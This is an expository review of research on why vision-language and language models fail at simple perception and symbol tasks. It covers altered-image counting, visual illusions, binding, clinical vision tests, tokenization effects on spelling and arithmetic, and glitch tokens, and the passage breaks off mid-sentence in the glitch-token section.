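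Five leading models from the first half of 2025 correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%. They counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 2% of the time, and 94% of their answers gave the usual number. They scored 18% on altered shoe logos and less than 1% on altered car logos.

Vo and colleagues also ran two of the models five times on every question. On average, the models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time and rated their own confidence at 91%. These results fit Schneier and Sanders's claim that machines show no doubt when they are wrong, but not their claim that machine errors are scattered at random, since anyone who knew the usual counts could have predicted most of these answers.

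People make the same mistake when they see a picture very briefly, but rarely when they have longer to look. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people, each of whom saw ten pictures, half of them altered. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds answered correctly for 50% of the altered animals and gave the usual number for 34%. Those who had two seconds answered correctly for 94% and gave the usual number for 5%.

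The comparison slightly favors the people, who could have become suspicious after the first odd animal. But giving a model the same warning didn't always help. When Vo and colleagues showed OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini a labeled example of an animal with an extra leg before each question, its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Some of its responses included doubts about whether the label was correct.

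### Missing, unused or overridden

A model that gives the usual number hasn't necessarily ignored the picture. The encoder may have lost a dog's fifth leg, leaving the language model to make a sensible guess, just as a person who glimpsed the dog through fog would say it had four legs. Or the language model may have received evidence of the fifth leg and answered "four" anyway.

Researchers can separate these possibilities with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a network. If the probe can tell four legs from five using only the encoder's output, that output contains the answer. Vo and colleagues trained probes at three stages of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, and compared the probes' answers with those of the complete model. The pictures showed either animals with four or five legs or plain drawings of four or five rectangles, so guessing would give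 50% accuracy.

| Stage | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95% | 99% |
| Probe after the projection layer | 91% | 98% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 89% | 100% |
| Answer of the complete model | 50% | 66% |

The information remained available through almost all of the model's processing, but the model still answered "four" for more than 99% of the five-legged animals. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found the same gap between encoded information and answers in two small models with different encoders. Probes on the encoders' output were at least 99% accurate at counting crossings and at judging whether circles overlapped. The complete models counted crossings correctly only 33% and 38% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

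Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the image with what it has memorized, but this can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has strong expectations about how many rectangles a drawing contains, yet the model got a third of the drawings wrong even though its last layer held the answer. Some of the trouble must come from turning visual information into words, and expectation then makes it worse.

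Each probe learned from thousands of labeled examples of a single question, and the language model had no such practice. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information is present, not that it is in a form the model has learned to use. For the animal pictures, a probe might also have detected traces of editing instead of counting legs, because an image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones. This doesn't apply to the rectangles, circles and lines, which the researchers drew with code.

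The probed models are also small, and outsiders can't run the same test on commercial models whose weights are secret. In one comparison, a version of LLaVA-OneVision with the same encoder but a much larger language model was far better at naming the circled letter, which suggests that the language part limits the small models.

The encoder probably does lose some detail. The models did worse on car logos than on shoe logos, perhaps because a car's emblem takes up so little of the picture. But tripling the width of the pictures, from 384 to 1,152 pixels, raised average accuracy only from 15% to 18%, so a lack of pixels can't explain most of the errors.

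Vo and colleagues provide stronger evidence that expectation matters, because they changed the expectation and measured the effect on the answers. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered average accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. By subtraction, the share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, so the models often miscounted even when they didn't give the expected answer.

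An expectation can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. The models couldn't have memorized these grids, because the researchers had just invented them.

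Changing the prompt had mixed results. An instruction to rely only on what is visible raised average accuracy by about 2 percentage points. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 10% to 61% when it received labeled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. But three-quarters of the animals in the test had five legs, so a model given the hint could have scored well by answering "five" regardless of the image. With the same examples and hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number of legs but was still right only 8% of the time.

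Training made a bigger difference. Moondream-2B, a very small model whose counting function marks the location of each object and then counts the marks, counted the legs correctly on 74% of the altered animals. It did badly on some of the other tasks and scored zero on the grids with one odd cell. Still, its success with legs shows that a network that takes in images and text can avoid the error, and that using a larger model isn't necessarily the solution. Among the ordinary open models that Vo and colleagues tested, the larger ones gave the expected answer more often.

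### Keeping features with their objects

A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colors and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. To tell the pictures apart, a viewer has to keep each color with the right shape, which psychologists call binding. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) attribute these models' trouble with several objects at once to the binding problem, in which the features of objects represented together can interfere with each other.

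Some mistakes on BlindTest look much like an error people make. In 1982 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported that people who briefly saw several colored letters while attending to something else sometimes combined the shape of one with the color of another. They called these errors illusory conjunctions. Similarly, when models misidentified the circled letter, they tended to name one of its neighbors, as if the circle were around the wrong letter.

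The binding account predicts more errors when objects are crowded or alike. This matches the effect of spacing on BlindTest, and *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) also describes a noticeable drop in performance when objects are cluttered or share features. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found more direct evidence in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* by looking inside vision-language models. The models they studied track objects with a kind of index based on position, which works the same way whatever the object is, and the paper traces binding errors to failures of this mechanism. Such an index would make objects that are close together easy to confuse.

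People can usually avoid illusory conjunctions by attending to one object after another. A reasoning model takes more time before answering, but it doesn't necessarily process the image again. The reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 72% on BlindTest, compared with 73% for the ordinary version.

Tools for cropping and enlarging the image come closer to giving a model a second look. Vo and colleagues gave these tools to o4-mini, which used them on about 30% of the altered pictures. It answered correctly on 52% of those, compared with 25% on the whole test. This only suggests that the tools help, because the model chose when to use them and may have chosen easier questions.

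Binding failures can't fully explain these errors either. If a model only mixed up a dog's legs, its wrong answers should include three and six as well as four. The near-total preference for four requires an expectation that dogs have four legs.

### Clinical tests and agnosia

Clinicians use standard tests to find out which part of a patient's vision is impaired. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) gave 51 visual tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine of the tests came from collections used with patients and 22 from experimental psychology. They compared the models' scores with published scores for healthy adults where these existed, and otherwise with the scores of 60 people they tested online.

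Clinicians usually consider a score impaired if it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were impaired on 18 of 50 tests, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. The three models had similar strengths and weaknesses. On average they did slightly better than people at recognizing objects, for example from outlines or silhouettes. They did much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles. They could name separate letters and shapes as well as people could, but were much less accurate when the same items overlapped.

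The clinical standard can make a small shortfall look serious. If healthy people average 98% on an easy test with a standard deviation of one point, a score of 95% counts as impaired. Some of the tests also had only five questions. Most of the naming tasks were in the recognition group, so the models may have done better there partly because they are good at naming things.

The pattern can be compared to visual agnosia, a condition in which people can't recognize things by sight even though their eyes and general intelligence are largely intact. Neurologists traditionally distinguish two forms. People with apperceptive agnosia have trouble perceiving shapes and typically can't copy or match simple figures. People with associative agnosia can often copy a drawing accurately but don't know what it shows.

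The models' difficulty with matching shapes resembles apperceptive agnosia, but patients with that condition usually have trouble recognizing objects too, whereas the models recognized objects at least as well as healthy people. This combination is nearly the reverse of associative agnosia. Tangtartharakul and Storrs conclude that an artificial system can master complex object recognition without the basic visual concepts that people acquire with no explicit training. In this case the error is evidence about structure, because it suggests that recognition depends less on those basic abilities in the models than in people.

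The analogy also fails because agnosia usually follows brain damage, so the patient has lost an ability that the models probably never acquired. As a possible explanation, Tangtartharakul and Storrs point out that captions name objects but rarely describe how lines and edges are arranged. They also cite a study of open models by Huang and colleagues (2025), which found that the encoders represent such relations well enough but the language part uses them poorly without further training.

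### Progress since 2017

Models have improved greatly at describing whole scenes. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 pictures, half of them everyday photographs from a standard collection and half film stills showing complicated social behavior. Twenty people described each picture, and other people voted for the best description, which became the standard for judging the rest.

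For the film stills, the four older models wrote worse descriptions than even the lowest-ranked human ones. The five newer models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, wrote descriptions nearly as good as the highest-ranked human ones. They rarely missed or misidentified relevant objects, or invented ones that weren't there. They did about as well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so they can't have relied on having seen the stills in training.

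The remaining difference between the models and people was that the models sometimes relied on different parts of a picture, even when their descriptions were good. Murlidaran and Eckstein found this by covering a third of each picture at a time and measuring how much the description changed.

These results are compatible with the failures on BlindTest and the altered animals, because a one-sentence description of a scene seldom requires an exact count or a judgment about whether two edges touch. The newer models also had instructions to leave out objects that didn't help explain the scene, and an omission counted as an error only if the best human description had mentioned the object.

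Progress on precise questions has been less even. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 31% on the altered pictures, compared with 20% for the best of the five models that Vo and colleagues tested first. GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 85% of the time but was right about only 5% of the altered animals. Grok-4, another model from 2025, scored 18% overall. In January 2026, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* reported that many models still gave the same answer about a classic illusion after the picture had changed.

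Researchers were still working on both problems in the spring of 2026. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) uses BlindTest as one of its benchmarks, and *CounterCount* (2026) examines how prior knowledge biases counting. But GPT-5 and Grok-4 are now more than a year old, so their scores don't show whether the newest models still miss the fifth leg.

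## Visual illusions in people and in models

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog gives the usual answer for dogs. Answers about visual illusions are harder to interpret, because a famous illusion has two usual answers. The Müller-Lyer figure consists of two equal lines, one with arrowheads and the other with arrow tails. Books and websites explain that the lines are the same length but the one with tails looks longer. A vision-language model has probably learned both facts, so it could give either answer without comparing the lines.

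### Why illusions are informative about people

The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them with a ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* treats this as the classic illustration of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that perceptual systems use considerably less information than the person has. If the error came from a false belief about the lines, measuring them would remove it, so the error probably arises in perception rather than in judgment.

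The form of an illusion can also show what perception computes. A gray bar looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. In *The Müller-Lyer illusion as seen by an artificial neural network*, García-Garibay and de Lafuente (2015) infer from this that the visual system judges an object's luminance relative to its surroundings.

### Illusions in networks without language

A network that has never processed text can't have learned what people say about illusions, but several such networks make humanlike errors. Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained fifty small networks to judge how much light a surface reflects. The light that reaches the eye from a surface has an intensity S that depends on the surface's reflectance R and the illumination I:

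S = R × I

The networks received only S and had to estimate R, a problem with no unique solution. If all three values lie between 0 and 1, an intensity of 0.7 could come from a surface with a reflectance of 0.7 in full light, a perfectly white surface in weaker light, or anything in between. The networks therefore had to learn which combinations were likely. Dark surroundings often mean dim light, and a patch that reflects a fair amount of light when the illumination is dim is probably pale.

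Corney and Lotto then showed the networks a patch of intensity 0.5 on plain backgrounds. On average, the networks' estimates were 0.36 too high against the darkest background and 0.17 too low against the lightest. People make the same errors, and the dark background has the larger effect on them too. The networks had seen only artificial scenes, none of which contained an illusion.

The training data affected which illusions the networks reproduced. In White's illusion, a gray patch seems to take on some of the tone of its surroundings instead of contrasting with them. The networks reproduced this illusion only when their training included scenes with one layer of surfaces in front of another.

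Corney and Lotto concluded that all visual animals must experience such illusions because they all face the same ambiguity, but this seems too strong in light of later results. In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained networks to remove noise or blur from photographs, then tested them on five brightness illusions. The simpler networks shifted the brightness in the same direction as people in about 80% of cases. A much deeper denoising network failed to reproduce three of the five illusions and showed only very small effects on the other two.

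Some networks also produce errors about length and motion. In *The Müller-Lyer Illusion in a Computational Model of Biological Object Recognition* (2013), Zeman, Obst and colleagues trained a model of the brain's visual pathway to tell short lines from long ones, and it showed a humanlike bias on the Müller-Lyer figure. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018), Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frames of videos that visitors to Disney World recorded with cameras on their caps. When they gave it a still picture of the "rotating snakes", rings of colored segments that most people see turning, the frames it predicted contained rotation in the direction people report. The predicted frames contained almost no rotation when the colors were in an order that looks still to people.

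The snake result may be fragile. Rosario (2025), citing Kirubeswaran and Storrs's *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023), notes that the effect isn't robust across instances of the network and doesn't consistently match measurements of people. These experiments show that a network can make humanlike errors without being trained on people's reports. A vision-language model might do the same through its image encoder, but it can also draw on the written descriptions.

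### Illusions that are not there

One way to separate the two is to change a famous figure so that the illusion disappears. In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), the psychologist Tomer Ullman did this with ten illusions. For example, he drew Müller-Lyer arrows with lines of very different lengths, and replaced the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He called these pictures illusion-illusions because only a system that mistakes them for the famous figures would see an illusion in them.

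GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models among the eight Ullman tested, recognized the real illusions but also reported most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. When he began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they reported nearly all of the illusion-illusions as illusions. They even reported illusions in some of the plain pictures he included as controls.

Ullman counted a model's response to a real illusion as humanlike if it either gave the illusory answer or explained the illusion. The models' good scores on real illusions therefore don't show that they saw what people see. He thought it more likely that they had matched the picture to similar ones from training. A person who knows the checkerboard illusion, in which two equally bright squares look different, might glance at a version with unequal squares and call them equal, but Ullman expects that person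 to notice the mistake on a closer look. He assumed how people would answer without testing them, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Equal lines and unequal lines

VI-Probe, the test introduced in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, applies the same idea to 27 illusions and 15 models, most of them from 2025. The parts of a figure that cause the illusion, such as the arrowheads, are its inducers. For most of the illusions, VI-Probe includes:

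- original figures, in which the two lines or shapes are equal and the inducers are present
- altered figures, which keep the inducers but contain a real difference
- controls for both, without the inducers

The researchers asked about physical facts, for example "Are the two black lines of equal length?" They also asked the opposite question, whether the lines differed in length, and counted an item as correct only if the model got both right, so a model that always answered "yes" would score zero.

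| Model | Original figures | Altered figures | Original controls | Altered controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

The last column is the illusion multiplier, which compares the change in accuracy with and without inducers:

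R = |original figures − altered figures| / |original controls − altered controls|

For GPT-5, this is (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97, so its accuracy fell about twice as far when the inducers were present. GPT-5 noticed the real difference in about half of the controls, so poor vision alone can't explain why it almost always missed the difference in the famous figures. The researchers conclude that its memory of the original overrode the picture.

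They explain other models' results differently. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, rarely detected a real difference even in the controls, which suggests a problem with vision rather than memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better on the altered pictures and seems to have relied more on what they showed. Both models have a low R, but for opposite reasons, so the four accuracies are more informative than that ratio.

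The researchers propose that memory and perception compete in Claude Opus 4.1. Its accuracy on the altered figures rose from 22% to 40% as the alterations became stronger, while GPT-5's stayed between 0% and 5%. But on the controls, both models became less accurate as the alterations became stronger. This is odd because a larger difference should be easier to see, and it makes R harder to interpret.

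The researchers also showed models the inducers by themselves. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. With the central circles removed, GPT-5 still answered every time that they were the same size. It did the same with Müller-Lyer arrowheads that had no lines between them, but this result is weaker evidence of recall. As *Complex cells decrease errors for the Müller-Lyer illusion* notes, people still experience that illusion without the lines, so a model could reasonably take the question to be about the gaps between the arrowheads.

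For the illusions of size and length, the researchers told GPT-5 to set aside its knowledge and judge only by what was visible. Its accuracy on altered figures rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, but its accuracy on originals fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. The researchers describe this as a switch from recall to visual analysis.

But accurate visual analysis would have produced good scores on both. Under the same instruction, GPT-5 got every original control right, so it judged equal shapes to be unequal only when the inducers were present. People make this error too, so GPT-5 may have had a humanlike illusion that its memory of the correct answer normally hid. Or it may have answered "different" whenever it recognized a famous figure and had been told to ignore what it knew. The yes-or-no answers can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show which shape GPT-5 judged to be larger.

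A newer model did much better on similar figures with help. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, reached 90.48% accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6. They used special prompts and took the majority of five answers. Before prompting the model, they ran software that weakened or removed many of the inducers and, in some cases, laid one shape over the other so that any size difference appeared as an edge. Because the software did so much of the comparison, the score shows little about how the model would do on its own.

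### How it is and how it looks

Eiji Watanabe, who led the study of the rotating snakes, later tested whether models' answers follow the direction of an illusion. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), Watanabe made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some had the normal inducers (the parts of a drawing that cause the illusion), some had reversed ones and some had none. Reversing the arrowheads and tails of the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, should make the other line look longer.

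He asked about every drawing at eight levels of instruction. For the Müller-Lyer figure, these were:

1. A false statement that the line that normally looks shorter is slightly longer, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"
2. The neutral question, "Which line looks longer?"
3. The same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances
4. A question about physical fact, "Which line is actually longer?"
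5. The question about appearance, with the information that the figure is an illusion
6. The same, with the kind of illusion
7. The same, with the name of the illusion
8. The true statement that the lines are the same length, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"

The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with reasoning on and off. With three wordings per level and 16 repetitions, this gave 460,800 answers.

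When Watanabe asked what was physically true, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku gave it 3% of the time with reasoning and 13% without. Both models gave it more often when he asked how things looked. Even after he stated the truth, they gave it 71% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and setting. Naming the illusion didn't reduce the illusion answers, but warning the models not to be fooled did.

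These percentages could be misleading, because "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to pick a line, and some models may prefer the word "top". Watanabe therefore calculated a direction measure from the answers that named a side:

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side

Suppose a model names a line in each of 100 drawings and always picks the top one. If the inducers favor the top line in half of the drawings and the bottom line in the other half, D is 0.5, which indicates no illusion. After being told the truth, Sonnet with reasoning had an average D of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96), and its D on the Müller-Lyer figure was 1. Haiku without reasoning had an average D of 0.55, so most of its illusion answers had little to do with the inducers.

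D doesn't apply to illusions tested with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a still pattern seems to move. For these, Watanabe subtracted the rate of illusion answers on the controls from the rate on the illusions. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see a triangle between three notched discs. When the notches face outward, people see no triangle, but the models reported one at least 90% of the time. The models also reported motion in at least 94% of answers about altered versions of the Ouchi and Pinna-Brelstaff figures. Ullman's illusion-illusion therefore still occurs in models from 2026.

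The models' answers about the rotating snakes illusion gave evidence of both recognition and a response to the picture itself. The models nearly always said that the control version was rotating, as if they had recognized the figure and given its usual description. But when they were asked neutrally which way the real versions seemed to turn, 99% of the directions Sonnet gave with reasoning on matched the one predicted for people. Haiku gave the same direction regardless of the order of the colors.

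### Seeing an illusion or knowing the description

The two larger studies got different results mostly because their questions differed. GPT-5 usually answered that the shapes in the original figures were equal, while Watanabe's models usually answered that one looked larger. When Watanabe asked about the physical facts, his models also avoided the illusion.

His results don't show whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 would avoid GPT-5's mistake on the altered figures. The lines or shapes in his illusion drawings were always equal, so a model could have answered the factual question correctly from memory. He included real differences of 10% only in drawings without inducers, and Sonnet nearly always noticed them.

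The persistence of an illusion is also much weaker evidence about models than about people. A person who knows that two lines are equal and still reports that one looks longer is probably describing an experience that knowledge can't change. A model could give the same answer because it has learned that people still see a difference after being told the lines are equal. Both explanations predict the model's answer about equally well, so the answer is little evidence for one over the other.

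The reversed drawings rule out a preference for one side and simple recall of a single picture, but not a learned rule that the line with tails looks longer, which would work on any new drawing. The false statements don't rule out such a rule either. When Watanabe told the models that the wrong line was longer, between 81% and 87% of the answers that named a side still followed the illusion. Sonnet mostly went along with such statements on controls, so the drawing clearly mattered, but a model that applied the rule would also have resisted them on the illusion drawings. Watanabe acknowledges that his data can't separate a humanlike illusion from learned descriptions. He tested only two models, both from one developer. He also tested no people, so "the illusion side" is the side that earlier research on people would predict for his drawings.

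Measuring the strength of the illusion would be a better test, because descriptions usually state which line looks longer but not by how much. In people, the size of the Müller-Lyer effect depends partly on the angle of the fins and the length of the lines. Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured color illusions in their networks by finding the color that, on a neutral background, produced the same response as a test patch in colored surroundings. The networks' illusions differed in strength from people's, even where the direction was similar. Researchers could similarly test a vision-language model by changing the length of a plain line until the model classified it as equal to a line with fins. If the error varied with the angle of the fins as it does in people, a learned description would be an unlikely explanation.

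## Spelling, numbers and rare tokens

Language models also make well-known mistakes about spelling and numbers, which many people blame on tokens. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), most models at the time said "strawberry" contains two r's. Some also said 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Experiments that change the tokens or do without them suggest that tokens cause some of these mistakes but only contribute to others.

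### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most language models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, which Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*. The method starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbors that occurs most often in a collection of text, and joins that pair into a new token. It then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

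Suppose the text contains "berry" four times, "dry" three times, "merry" twice and "her" once:

| Step | Most common pair | berry | merry | dry | her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | b e r r y | m e r r y | d r y | h e r |
| Merge 1 | r + y (9 times) | b e r ry | m e r ry | d ry | h e r |
| Merge 2 | e + r (7 times) | b er ry | m er ry | d ry | h er |
| Merge 3 | er + ry (6 times) | b erry | m erry | d ry | h er |

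Software then splits new text by applying the merges in the same order, so "herd" becomes "h", "er" and "d". Real vocabularies are much larger, with about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 and about 128,000 in Llama 3. Many common words are single tokens.

The model receives each token as its number in the vocabulary, not as letters. It uses that number to look up a vector, a long list of numbers that training has adjusted. In the toy vocabulary, "erry" is the tenth entry, and nothing about the number 10 indicates that the token contains two r's. Zhang, Cao and You point out in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) that if "strawberry" begins with the token "str", a model that hasn't learned how many r's are in "str" will miscount from the start.

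### Learning to spell without letters

Models learn a good deal of spelling indirectly. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the token vectors of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, held enough information to spell up to a third of the vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that related strings break into different tokens. A rare form of a word may split into short pieces that reveal part of its spelling, and it appears in much the same contexts as the common form.

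Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, looked for knowledge of words' letters in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put each word in a sentence that contained no question about it, then trained linear probes on the model's internal representation of the word. In all 16 models, the probes identified first and last letters better than predictors given only simple facts about the word, such as its length. For the last letter, about 70% of this advantage was already present in the token vectors, before the network processed them.

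Larger models didn't reliably store more spelling information. But when the prompt asked for a letter, a second signal appeared in the later layers, at the position where the model gives its answer, and it was stronger in larger models. In the smallest model, the probe was worse at reading the last letter from the answer position than from the word itself. A small model can therefore store a word's spelling and still have trouble using it.

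### Counting letters

Zhang and colleagues tested separately whether counting is harder when a model doesn't receive individual letters and when it has no room to keep a running total. They gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's and asked how many a's each contained. Some strings had no separators, and the tokenizer cut them into chunks of several letters. In others, quotation marks and commas around each letter made it a separate token. The model either answered immediately or wrote out its steps first.

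| Strings | Immediate answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters, in chunks | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| 10–20 letters, separated | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 30–40 letters, in chunks | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 30–40 letters, separated | 7.9% | 56.1% |

For the shorter strings, removing either obstacle helped somewhat, and removing both nearly eliminated the errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of written steps to the architecture. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. If it writes down a running total, it can read the total back and continue. With the longer strings in chunks, however, the model made more errors when it wrote out steps, perhaps because it had to work out the contents of each chunk and the mistakes added up.

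Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, disagreed that tokens cause the errors. They asked open models to count letters in 500 English words and forced the software to supply each word one letter at a time, which didn't improve the answers. But words rarely appeared in that form in the models' training data, and the change didn't help the models keep count. The experiment shows that separating the letters isn't enough to fix the errors, as the first column of the table also suggests.

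Written reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at counting letters in Xu and Ma's words from 82.4% to nearly 100%, even with ordinary tokens. Writing out a word letter by letter can help because the model produces the separate letters itself and can then count them. This works only if the model knows the spelling, which is more likely for an English word than for a random string.

Models are also better at counting letters than at locating them. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On average, they counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but located its last occurrence only 32% of the time. Counting accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word (−0.05), but it fell as the letter occurred more often (−0.31). *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) similarly found that most models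 failed on words in which a letter appears more than twice, as the "r" does in "strawberry". In *CharBench*, accuracy at finding a letter's first occurrence fell as the token containing it got longer (−0.23). Long tokens seem to interfere more with locating letters than with counting them.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model that miscounts letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on words containing the target letter one, two or three times. The models were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1". Probes could recover the count from the earlier layers, and some components in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. Datta and colleagues concluded that the models often compute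 the right count and then suppress it.

In Acharya and colleagues' counting tests, probes did no better than simple predictors based on features such as a word's length or which letters it contains, until the researchers chose words for which these shortcuts didn't work. A probe that seems to find a count may therefore only be detecting that the word is long. This is a reason for caution about Datta and colleagues' claim that the model has already worked out the count, which depends on probes, but not about their evidence that late components work against the right answer.

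### Digit groups and addition

Byte-pair encoding can also split numbers inconsistently. In GPT-3's vocabulary, 710 might have its own token while 711 does not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a more regular system, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left. People group digits from the right, so that each group has a fixed place value. Singh and Strouse compared the two directions by adding commas to numbers, which forced the tokenizer to group from the right.

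| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5 accuracy | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 accuracy | 84.4% | 98.9% |

When digits are grouped from the right, each group of the answer in this example is the sum of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 = 536, and 302 + 529 = 831. When digits are grouped from the left, the groups don't line up, because the answer has one more digit than either of the numbers being added. The middle groups, 208 and 945, add up to 1153, but the middle group of the answer is 315.

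GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of addition problems right when the answer was longer than both numbers and the digits were grouped into tokens from the left. In almost every wrong answer, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which is the first digit of the answer's second token, was wrong. More carries make addition harder for people, but they had no clear effect on GPT-3.5.

Commas might have helped only because numbers with commas are familiar from training. Singh and Strouse therefore tried other separators, such as "8#302#080", and found that these worked about as well as commas. Separators that grouped the digits from the left didn't help, and neither did extra spaces, which gave the model more tokens to process. Accuracy also recovered when GPT-3.5 rewrote the problem with commas before solving it. The model could add, but the way the digits were grouped in the input caused errors.

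The regular error pattern suggested to Singh and Strouse that GPT-3.5 was following a systematic procedure instead of loosely matching the problem to similar ones. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) supports the same interpretation for Llama 3 8B. When that model added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and that digit was often not the last. An error of exactly 100 would be strange if the model estimated quantities, but not if it handled digits separately.

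### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes this error to tokenization. The tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 above 9.9, because 11 is larger than 9.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B always answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" wrong in the format used for chat, and always answered it right when the same question followed a plain "Q:". The numbers were the same in both prompts, so the way they break into tokens can't fully explain the error. Tokens might contribute to the mistake, but something about the chat format determined whether the model made it.

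A second explanation is that the model applies a rule for whole numbers to the digits after the decimal point. An answer from Qwen2.5-7B in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) fits this explanation. The model correctly planned to compare the whole-number parts first and then the decimal parts, but then reasoned that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Although writing out steps helps a lot with counting, it didn't prevent the error here. A single answer can't show how common this error is, and the steps a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

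Another popular suggestion is that the model has learned from text in which 9.11 comes after 9.9, such as software version numbers, dates and Bible verses. This could also explain why the format matters, if some formats make those readings more likely. A direct test would be to state that the numbers are prices or lengths and see whether the error disappears.

### Glitch tokens

Some tokens cause much stranger behavior. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to "glitch tokens" such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which could make a model produce garbled or unrelated text. Land and Bartolo explain how these tokens arise in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A string that is common in the first collection but almost absent from the second gets a token that the model is barely trained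 on.

Training adjusts a token's input vector when the token appears in the text. Without those adjustments, the vector stays near its small starting value, or shrinks toward zero if the training method gradually reduces unused weights. If the token later appears in a prompt, the model receives a vector with no learned meaning. Merging short tokens into longer ones can also leave the short ones almost unused. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome", which the tokenizer rarely uses because the longer token exists.

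Land and Bartolo searched for such tokens by looking for unusual vectors, then checked whether the model could produce each token in a prompt designed to make it repeat the token. Typically between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary failed. Comparing models with the same tokenizer shows that the training data matter:

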